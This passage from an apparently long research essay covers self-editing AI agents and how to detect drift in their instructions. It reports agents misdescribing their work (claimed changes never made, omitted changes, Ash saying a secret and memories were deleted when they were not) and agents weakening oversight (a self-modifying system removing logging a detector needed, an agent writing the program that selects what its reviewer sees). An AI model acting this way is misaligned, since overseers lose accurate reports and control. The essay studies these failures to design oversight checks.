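
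The true rate is probably higher. Two researchers read 600 requests by hand, and the score had flagged only 55% of the serious mismatches they found. The published error rates imply that the 600 included 42 serious mismatches, 19 of them among the 569 requests the score had passed. If 3.3% of all passed requests contain serious mismatches, as in this sample, the overall rate is closer to 5% than 2%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample, and it excludes descriptions that were only partly wrong.

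Even a low error rate matters over a long series of edits. If each of thirty descriptions has an independent 2% chance of being seriously wrong, there is a 45% chance that at least one is. At 5% each, the chance is 79%.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote little more than a placeholder. These shares varied a lot between agents.

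| Agent | Requests with a serious mismatch | Commonest type of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8.7% | Changes claimed but not made (74.0%) |
| Cursor | 4.5% | Scope understated (52.8%) |
| Claude Code | 0.9% | Too few cases (2 flagged) |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.8% | Scope understated (41.9%) |
| Devin | 0.4% | Scope understated (41.0%) |

The high share of invented changes is less worrying than it looks. More than half of the flagged requests came from GitHub Copilot, and the projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a request contains any changes, and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Many of these descriptions were therefore probably plans that the agent never carried out. An agent could also promise to add a rule to its standing instructions and never write it, but anyone who looked for the rule in the file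 would see that it was missing.

Omissions are harder to notice, because the reader doesn't know what to look for. They were the most common problem when agents did refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), making up 40.5% of the mismatches there. Refactoring is probably the coding task most like condensing an instruction file, and agents can lose rules when they condense. The score is also bad at finding small omissions, because a long description that leaves out one important line still has a suitable length and mentions the right files.

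Most of the descriptions passed, though, and other work also suggests that agents usually describe their code changes about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared descriptions with the changed code using CodeBERT embeddings. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. An average of 0.94 is hard to interpret, because three quarters of the agents' descriptions scored above 0.91 and even the lowest scored 0.72. It would help to know the score for a description paired with somebody else's code. A similarity score also doesn't show whether a description states the direction of a change correctly.

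### From one edit to several

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) comes closest to comparing how agents describe single edits with how they describe a series. The study sampled 647 pull requests by agents and 571 by people. For single commits, Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a message from the code change alone, then measured how similar the real message was to it. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. GPT-4o also rated the messages, giving agents a median of only 4 out of 10 and people 2.

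For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb measured how similar the description was to the commit messages. Agents scored slightly lower than people, 0.86 against 0.88. The researchers conclude that agents describe individual commits precisely but struggle to combine several into a coherent summary.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, though it is what one would fear from a self-editing agent that can justify each change but not the total. The gap is only 0.02, and in the wider data set the median agent pull request contained a single commit, so in at least half of them the agent had no separate commits to combine. The measure also compares descriptions only with each other, not with the code, so an agent that left the same change out of both its commit message and its pull-request description would score well.

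Pham and Ghaleb report a further sign that agents rely on individual commits instead of reasoning about the changes as a whole. Of the features they examined, commit message length best predicted a good pull-request description. However, they judged descriptions by their similarity to the commit messages, and a longer message gives the description more text to match. A fairer test would give an agent the same thirty changes twice, once as a single commit and once as thirty, and compare the two summaries.

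The measured rate of wrong descriptions also depends heavily on how strict the check is. Pham and Ghaleb cite earlier work that found invented content in about 20% of automatically generated commit messages, many times the rate of serious mismatches that Gong and colleagues report in pull requests.

All of this concerns whether an agent correctly describes its changes to the text. Even a completely accurate commit message can omit the effects of an edit. In the logs that Rong He analysed, a typical edit broke nearly as many tasks as it fixed.

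### Actions that agents reported as done

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were much more like MJ Rathbun than a coding tool. All six ran on OpenClaw and could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases an agent said it had finished a job when the system showed otherwise. The researchers wanted to establish that such failures happen and did not try to estimate how often.

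In the best-known case, a researcher emailed a made-up password as a secret to Ash, an agent she did not own, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It then claimed that the secret was gone. The owner checked the mail provider's website and found the email still in the mailbox. Ash had wiped only its local setup, which removed its own access to the account.

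Ash did carry out the reset, but it was wrong about what the reset had achieved. A self-editing agent could make the same kind of mistake by deleting a rule from SOUL.md and reporting that the rule no longer applies, when AGENTS.md still contains a copy.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking whether a file had gone out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but it left the first two running. Ash evidently could have mentioned these problems in its original report, but it did so only in response to a pointed question that a user who doesn't suspect a problem won't ask.

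The most relevant case concerns Ash's edits to its own memory. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, demanded that it delete everything it had stored about them. Ash said it had "deleted" the memory, but it had only removed names, email addresses and descriptions of research from MEMORY.md and its daily logs. It also said "the record is gone", although the whole conversation was still in its context window. A second researcher noticed the inconsistency when Ash admitted in a private chat that it knew who Alex was.

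*Agents of Chaos* describes each of these statements as defensible in isolation, but says that together they formed a pattern Alex could credibly call dishonest. Of the published cases, this is the closest to an agent that explains each edit reasonably but misleads people about the result. But Ash was under unusual pressure. Alex kept rejecting its offers and demanding more, and Ash may have tried to end the argument by overstating what it had done.

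Ash refused to show Alex the whole memory file but offered the *diff*, a line-by-line record of what it had removed. Alex could have used that to see exactly what was gone without relying on Ash's description.

### Accounts of a longer past

There seems to be very little research on what agents leave out when they summarise a long record of their own work. *Agents of Chaos* charts the edits the agent Ash made to its files, so the data for a proper test existed, but none of the sixteen case studies has Ash summarise those edits. A few of the case studies do show agents describing their past.

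The day after the email reset, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote a long account for Moltbook that included the line "Nuclear options work". The reset had not worked, since the email was still on the server. Ash had repeated a mistake from a chat message in a public account, where people and other agents could take it as fact. An agent that writes its change report from earlier notes could similarly repeat an error from one note in every summary based on it.

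Ash also explained a conversation that it could not remember. A researcher asked whether it recalled a chat about missing emails from a few hours earlier, and Ash correctly answered that it kept only what was in its memory files. The researcher then pasted in a transcript. Ash reasonably listed the mistakes it could see in it, but also gave a motive for its behavior, saying, "I didn't want to admit it, so I deflected."

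The session that wrote this had no access to what had led the earlier session to its answers. Ash had already described itself as "deflecting" in the earlier chat, so the later session probably picked up that remark and added a motive. An agent that explains its old edits from a log is in much the same position. It can quote the reason it recorded at the time, but anything it adds is a guess.

In a third, more encouraging case, a researcher asked an agent named Jarvis to list all the emails from the last twelve hours, and Jarvis listed six. When the researcher told it to cross-check, it returned all eighteen and explained the discrepancy. The researcher was trying to trick Jarvis into revealing private data, but the exchange also shows that an agent can give an incomplete first answer even when it has the full record.

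Sometimes the record of an agent's edits to its own files is incomplete as an account of how its instructions changed. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to store a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher then added new rules to the document, including an instruction to try to get other agents to shut down, and Ash followed them. Even a complete summary of the edits to Ash's own files would have left out the new rules.

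Agents can also describe their past behaviour well when they have good records. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does simulated household tasks and, between stretches of work, reads its own logs and edits its weights. In one editing session, 1,366 of the 4,418 steps in its log had ended without an action. The agent reported that in every case its reply had hit the length limit before reaching an action. It then made an edit to reduce the problem, and the share of wasted steps on new tasks fell from 45.9% to 39.5%.

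The agent was less reliable about whether its changes had helped. In a different session, the number of completed tasks rose in its own small tests after an edit, but a larger test on tasks it had not used did not confirm the increase, and the agent withdrew the edit. If it had written a change report after the small tests, it would have honestly claimed an improvement that probably didn't exist. Fan and colleagues studied changes to weights, but an agent that judges a new instruction by a handful of recent conversations has the same problem.

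### Can a model tell that it has changed?

An agent without good records might still have some knowledge of how it behaves. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as making risky economic choices, without describing the behaviour to them. The models could then describe it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and they adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed how they behaved.

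If agents have this ability, they could describe their current behaviour in a change report even where their instruction files are misleading. But the report also needs to describe how they behaved before, and a model that correctly calls itself a risk-taker may not know that it used to be cautious.

The changes Betley and colleagues made were also in the weights. An agent that has edited its persona file has the same weights and can read the new description, so it can describe itself correctly just by repeating the file. Testing an agent whose file and behaviour disagree would show whether it knows more than that. The restored agent in *Layered Mutability* would be a good subject, since its file called for thorough answers but it gave hasty ones. If asked how thorough it was, it might well just repeat the file.

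*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested self-knowledge more directly. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "dust" produces in a model. He then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, identified the concept, and did so before the word had appeared in its own output, so that it could not have worked out the answer by reading what it had just written.

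Claude Opus 4.1 successfully reported an injection in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The model's reports of an injection were therefore usually credible, but the lack of a report was only weak evidence that there was no injection. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model successfully reports 20% of those, a trial without a successful report still has a 44% chance of containing one (0.8 / 1.8).

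The model also did much worse without the main experiment's explanation that Lindsey might inject thoughts. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

Detecting a change and identifying it are also different abilities. When Lindsey injected random patterns that stood for no known concept into a model at a high enough strength, the model detected something in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it gave had no discernible connection with one another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up that uses a similar prompt, grades the two abilities separately. The distinction matters to users too, because an agent's report that something in its instructions has changed is much less useful than a correct description of the change.

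These results probably carry over poorly to an edited text file. An injected pattern is sudden and unrelated to the conversation, while a persona file is there from the first word of every session. After months of small edits, the current version is normal for the agent, so there may be nothing unusual to detect. But the agent doesn't need introspection to find out what its instructions say. Its best method is to read the files, even though Lindsey had good reason to exclude answers that a model could get by reading its own output.

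Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on whether an agent can tell which edits it made. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked the model about it. In his example, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not only on the text.

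An agent reading its soul file weeks later has no such trace, because the internal activity behind each edit ended with the session. Unless somebody kept records, the agent can only guess who wrote a line, as MJ Rathbun did.

### Better models or better records

There is some evidence that more capable models give better accounts of themselves. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, performed best. Among the other models, performance did not track capability closely, and post-training made a large difference. Some older models tended to decline the tasks.

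The wide range of mismatch rates among coding agents can't settle the question, because those products differ in more than their models. For example, an agent that opens a pull request before it starts work is more likely to describe changes that never happen. The pull requests in Pham and Ghaleb's data are also old for this field, dating from December 2024 to July 2025, and current agents may well do better.

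There is better evidence that agents report accurately when they can see both texts and have a reason to compare them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes tests of Claude Code and Codex CLI on 40 projects in which the instruction file, AGENTS.md, was out of date and contradicted the existing code. After the researchers added one sentence to the agents' instructions, in all 160 runs the agents reported the conflicts they found. This is the best result for accurate reporting in any of these studies.

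The result covers only the conflicts that the agents found. They departed from the existing code in 62 of 720 choices, and they may have overlooked a conflict in some of these. The agents' behavior also depended heavily on the extra sentence. Without it, Claude Code's choices matched the existing code only 7.5% of the time and Codex CLI's only 0.8%. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. If good conduct depends this much on one sentence, it matters a great deal whether the agent can edit it.

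Coding agents can normally look at the diff before they describe their changes, but they still sometimes leave out important ones. Part of the reason may be that models often miss deleted lines when they compare two documents, as Fu and colleagues found. Running the planted-edit test with and without the diff would show how much the diff helps.

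## How can drift be detected without relying on the agent's account?

A self-editing agent could delete a sentence like the one that made Claude Code and Codex CLI report conflicts. People can look for drift without the agent's help by keeping old versions of its instructions, running fixed tests and having someone other than the agent read the changes. Each method misses some kinds of change, so they work best together.

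### A history that the agent can't alter

Nearly all the other checks depend on having the old text, so the user needs to keep a copy of every version where the agent can't edit or delete it. The unalterable log that Lam and colleagues propose would do the same for memory. An agent that can change its own records may damage them. In a case cited by So and colleagues, while modifying itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine removed logging that its hallucination detector relied on.

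The history should cover more than the instruction files. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends taking regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, and monitoring its behaviour against the baseline the provider originally assessed. *Layered Mutability* found that restoring an old persona file may not restore the old behaviour. A user who also has the old memory notes can restore them along with the file.

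Daily copies of the files take up little storage, about 22 MB a year at OpenClaw's default limit of 60,000 characters for the whole set. Privacy is a bigger concern, because memory notes can contain personal details that somebody later wants deleted.

Even a complete edit history can be hard to read. A model that retypes a whole file to change one rule may reword twenty others, and a comparison of the two versions will list every change. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method in which the model outputs only the passages to replace, insert or delete, and a program copies every other character exactly. The model can still choose to delete a rule, but it can't accidentally lose one in text it isn't editing.

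### Comparing with the baseline as well as the previous version

Comparison with the baseline catches slow drift, but the user still needs comparison with the previous version to find the edit responsible. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, gives a simple measure for consecutive versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining, acting or passing the request to a person. *D* is the share of a fixed set of requests on which the two versions choose differently. Replacing *g*ₜ with the baseline *g*₀ makes *D* a measure of cumulative drift.

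*D* doesn't show the direction of a change. If the agent switches from asking to acting on 6 of 50 requests and from acting to asking on another 6, *D* is 24%, even though the agent asks just as often as before. *D* also can't detect a change in an answer's content if the agent answers both before and after the update. *RADE* treats a value above zero as a reason to inspect the requests where the agent's behavior changed, not as a failure, since the update may have been an improvement.

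Comparing the current version with the baseline becomes tedious once the user has accepted many changes, because the same changes appear every time. The user can then make the current version the new baseline, but only after reading the whole comparison and accepting the result. If a program moved the baseline forward after every accepted edit, the check would only compare each version with the previous one.

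### An inventory of rules

Before an agent condenses its instructions, the user can list every rule and then check each one against the new text. *I cut my agent’s instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* is one user's account of doing this. The file had reached 54,825 bytes, almost the limit of 55,000 that the user had set for it. The user listed 62 obligations, 61 of them from the old file, and decided where each should go:

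- 25 stayed in the file meant to load at every session.
- 28 moved to skills, which load for particular kinds of task.
- 6 went to automatic checks.
- 3 went to reference files.

The user opened each destination before deleting anything. Several rules they remembered as being in a skill were only in private notes, and one was only in a session log, so a rewrite from memory would have dropped them all.

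The list has to be separate from anything the agent edits. In a small demonstration with five invented rules, the same user removed one rule from both the working list and its destination, so the two still matched. The checker found the omission because it used a third list the user had written beforehand.

An inventory detects deletions well but additions poorly. The demonstration checker matches exact wording, so a file passes if somebody adds a line that contradicts a rule but leaves the rule in place. It would also pass GEPA's changed note template, which kept the credential rules word for word. The checker flags every rewording of a listed line, even a harmless one, so a person or a model has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

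*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) reduces that work by recording an agent's tools, autonomy, memory, logging and approvals as fixed fields. If the charity's spending rule were two fields, "limit: £50" and "applies to: whole order", a program could report a change to "£80" and "each item" without having to interpret anything. The fields are useful only if they match what the agent does, so the program that places orders should enforce them too.

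### Fifty probes every ten edits

Behavioural probes test conduct directly, so they can detect a change whether it comes from the instruction file, the memory notes or a new model. Suppose an agent changes one line of its instructions every three days. Every ten edits, or about once a month, a program gives the current version the same 50 situations, records how often the agent acts without asking, and compares that rate with the baseline version's.

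*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the smallest shift that such a test can reliably detect:

*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((*ω*² + *σ*²/*K* + *σ*²/*K*) / *n*).

The number of situations is *n*, and *K* is the number of times each version faces each one. *ω*² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from one situation to another, and *σ*² measures how much one version's response varies when it meets the same situation again. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set the false-alarm rate at 5% and the chance of detecting a shift of size *δ* at 80%. With the paper's illustrative values, *ω*² = 1/9 and *σ*² = 1/6, the results for 50 situations are

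- one run each: *δ* = 2.80 × √(0.444 / 50) = 0.26
- ten runs each: *δ* = 2.80 × √(0.144 / 50) = 0.15

With one run per situation, the test reliably detects only shifts of 26 percentage points or more. Ten runs per situation lower this minimum to 15 points but require 500 runs per check. Even unlimited runs would lower it only to 13 points, so making the test much more sensitive requires more situations.

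Now suppose that the agent drifts by 6 points every ten edits and that the program uses ten runs per situation.

| Edits so far | Total shift | Chance of detection against the previous check | Chance of detection against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 12 points | 20% | 61% |
| 30 | 18 points | 20% | 92% |
| 40 | 24 points | 20% | 99% |

The first check would miss the shift four times in five. By the third month, the comparison with the baseline would almost certainly detect it, while the comparison with the previous check would be no more sensitive than at the start. If the agent drifted by 6 points and then stopped, though, any one check would probably miss it. Ten checks on an agent that hasn't changed also have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

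These figures are useful for planning but not exact. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and this test has 50. If each situation is run once, the user can instead apply the exact test used in the significance gate that So and colleagues studied. It counts only the cases where the two versions differ. Because drift can go either way, a significant result requires six changes in one direction and none in the other, compared with five for the gate.

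Anthropic had a similar problem with a change made by people. On 16 April 2026, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to make the agent less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, even if each version answers a given question the same way every time. Anthropic has since promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt.

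Rare harms are even harder to detect. According to calculations by So and colleagues, a gate would need about 200 paired runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a new harm that occurs in 0.8% of cases. With 50 runs, the chance would be 33%.

An agent may also have got worse even if a check finds no decline. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for certifying that it hasn't, which adds a safety margin to the measured result. For one comparison on 50 fresh tasks at 95% confidence, the margin is √(2 ln(1/0.05) / 50), or 35 points. They also warn that a set of tasks stops being independent evidence once its results influence later edits. The agent should therefore not receive its probe results, and the user should replace some of the situations from time to time. The user can still get a baseline score for the new situations if they have kept the baseline version and the model it ran on.

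### A reader who didn't make the edits

A reader can notice a worrying line that no probe would test, because probes cover only the situations that somebody thought of. The reader can be a second instance of a language model, running on its own instructions instead of the edited file. It should receive the baseline, the current version and a program-generated list of the differences, but not the agent's reasons, which might persuade it that each edit is harmless.

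*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a similar method for software. One agent writes a numbered list of the tasks a code change performs. The system then scores how far the change departs from the developer's request on a scale of 0 to 100, counting both ignored instructions and unrequested additions. The test set contains 118 changes that people had scored by hand.

For self-edits, the user can compare the reader's list with the agent's change report. In the charity example, the list should include "orders from regular suppliers no longer need approval". If the agent's report leaves this out, the treasurer can tell without reading the whole file. The reading takes only a few thousand words of model input.

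A reviewing model may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both use the same underlying model. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each overlook one important change in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook the same change 4% of the time. If half of each one's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, this rises to 11%. If they always make the same mistakes, it rises to 20%, and the reviewer catches nothing the agent missed.

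A model from a different developer may reduce the overlap but may not remove it. The user can measure how often the reader misses changes by planting a few known ones in a copy of the file. What the reader is asked also matters. The judge that passed GEPA's note template would have had a better chance of catching the problem if it had been asked to list everything that could change the agent's behaviour. Probes also help because they don't depend on a model noticing a line of text.

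### Which edits need a person's approval

Having a person approve every edit is an unreliable safeguard because people stop reading the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

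Anthropic published these figures to support its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no real project to protect, and they were approving commands, not changes to instructions. Even so, a user who must approve thirty small edits to a file is in much the same position.

The best reply is to ask users for approval less often and cover more changes in each request. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single requests, although people reject plans for many reasons besides safety. A user could read one comparison with the baseline each month and be asked to approve individual edits only when they change what the agent may do without asking, which tools it can use, or what it records and reports.

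The test built around the charity's agent has thirty edits. The ten on spending and staff addresses would need approval, and the twenty on matters such as file names and tone would take effect at once. Someone other than the agent has to sort them. Otherwise, an edit that reclassifies purchases from regular suppliers as routine might take effect without approval.

Frequent review can also remove much of the benefit of self-editing, since an agent that waits a week for permission to fix a mistake will keep repeating it until then. Lam and colleagues suggest letting memory updates take effect immediately and checking them in the background. This works well when the effects of an edit are easy to reverse, but poorly for the spending rule, because the agent may have bought the photocopier before anyone reviews the change.

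The strictest approach is to make some lines read-only, which worked well in So and colleagues' small test. But this can preserve a bad rule. If the rounding rule that Rong He planted had been read-only, the agent would have kept getting sums wrong however many failures it examined. The agent can still propose a change and show the failures behind it, and a person can then edit the line. Since this works only if somebody reads the proposals, the read-only section should be short, and the monthly review should include it.

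### Ouroboros, a system that combines several checks

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and code. One copy, named Hope, has been running since February 2026 and talks to people through seven channels, including email, voice calls and Discord. These people suggest improvements and complain about faults, but Hope decides which changes to pursue.

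| Part of the system | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and ordinary code | Change them after review, unless the owner has chosen the "light" mode, which blocks such edits |
| Identity profile | Rewrite it but not delete it |
| Files on governance | Change them after review, and only in the owner's "pro" mode |
| Constitution, a list of principles that is always in the prompt | No ordinary edits; the first five principles can't be deleted or demoted |
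| Spending limit and emergency stop | Nothing |

A panel of models reviews each proposed change against the constitution. Before the review, a program takes a *fingerprint* of the change, a short code that would differ if the text did. It checks the fingerprint again before saving, so the saved text is the text the panel read. A change can't pass cleanly if too few reviewers take part. In one setting, another reviewer also considers how the change affects the whole program, but the owner can switch to a cheaper setting that skips this review.

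The operator assigns tasks, chooses models and sets the budget through a separate channel. A supervising program outside the agent's code handles the stop command before the agent receives it, and ends every process. The operator can also restore an earlier version. Razzhigaev and colleagues treat a switch to another model as a change that needs an audit, because it can alter what the agent refuses to do while everything else looks the same.

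By 6 August, Hope had run for 161 days and accumulated 1,085 changes, nearly seven a day, and had written 94.2% of them itself. The panel had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts. Strict review by models evidently leaves room for a lot of self-editing, though these counts don't show how many of the changes were worthwhile. The panel reviewed 1,522 attempts in all, and if it had blocked 63.5% throughout, only about 556 would have passed. Either the panel has become stricter or many of the 1,085 changes aren't among those attempts.

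Razzhigaev and colleagues report that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, until people noticed and it added a guard against duplicates. It once deleted nearly all of its unsaved working files, which set off a rescue mechanism before the operator reset the system. Its register of recurring faults listed 40 types and 659 recurrences. In separate benchmark tests, the agent's stored lessons went out of date or came up in the wrong subject area. The researchers recorded no case of the agent resisting shutdown.

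One fault affected the checks themselves. Hope's in-depth reviews of its own code kept failing because the material had outgrown the context window, although the reviewing model had appeared to be unavailable. Hope fixed this by writing a program that selects the most connected files for review and keeps the total within the limit. The repair was sensible, but it means the agent wrote the program that determines what its reviewer reads.

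The agent can also propose changes to the review logic, though that code has extra protection. Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the final assessment to stay outside anything the system can edit. Ouroboros meets this standard for the stop command and the spending limit but not fully for review. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can share the agent's blind spots.

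Counts of Hope's changes and faults do not measure how far its behaviour has moved since February. The system saves every version, so the operator could measure this by running the February and August versions on the same model with the same set of probes.
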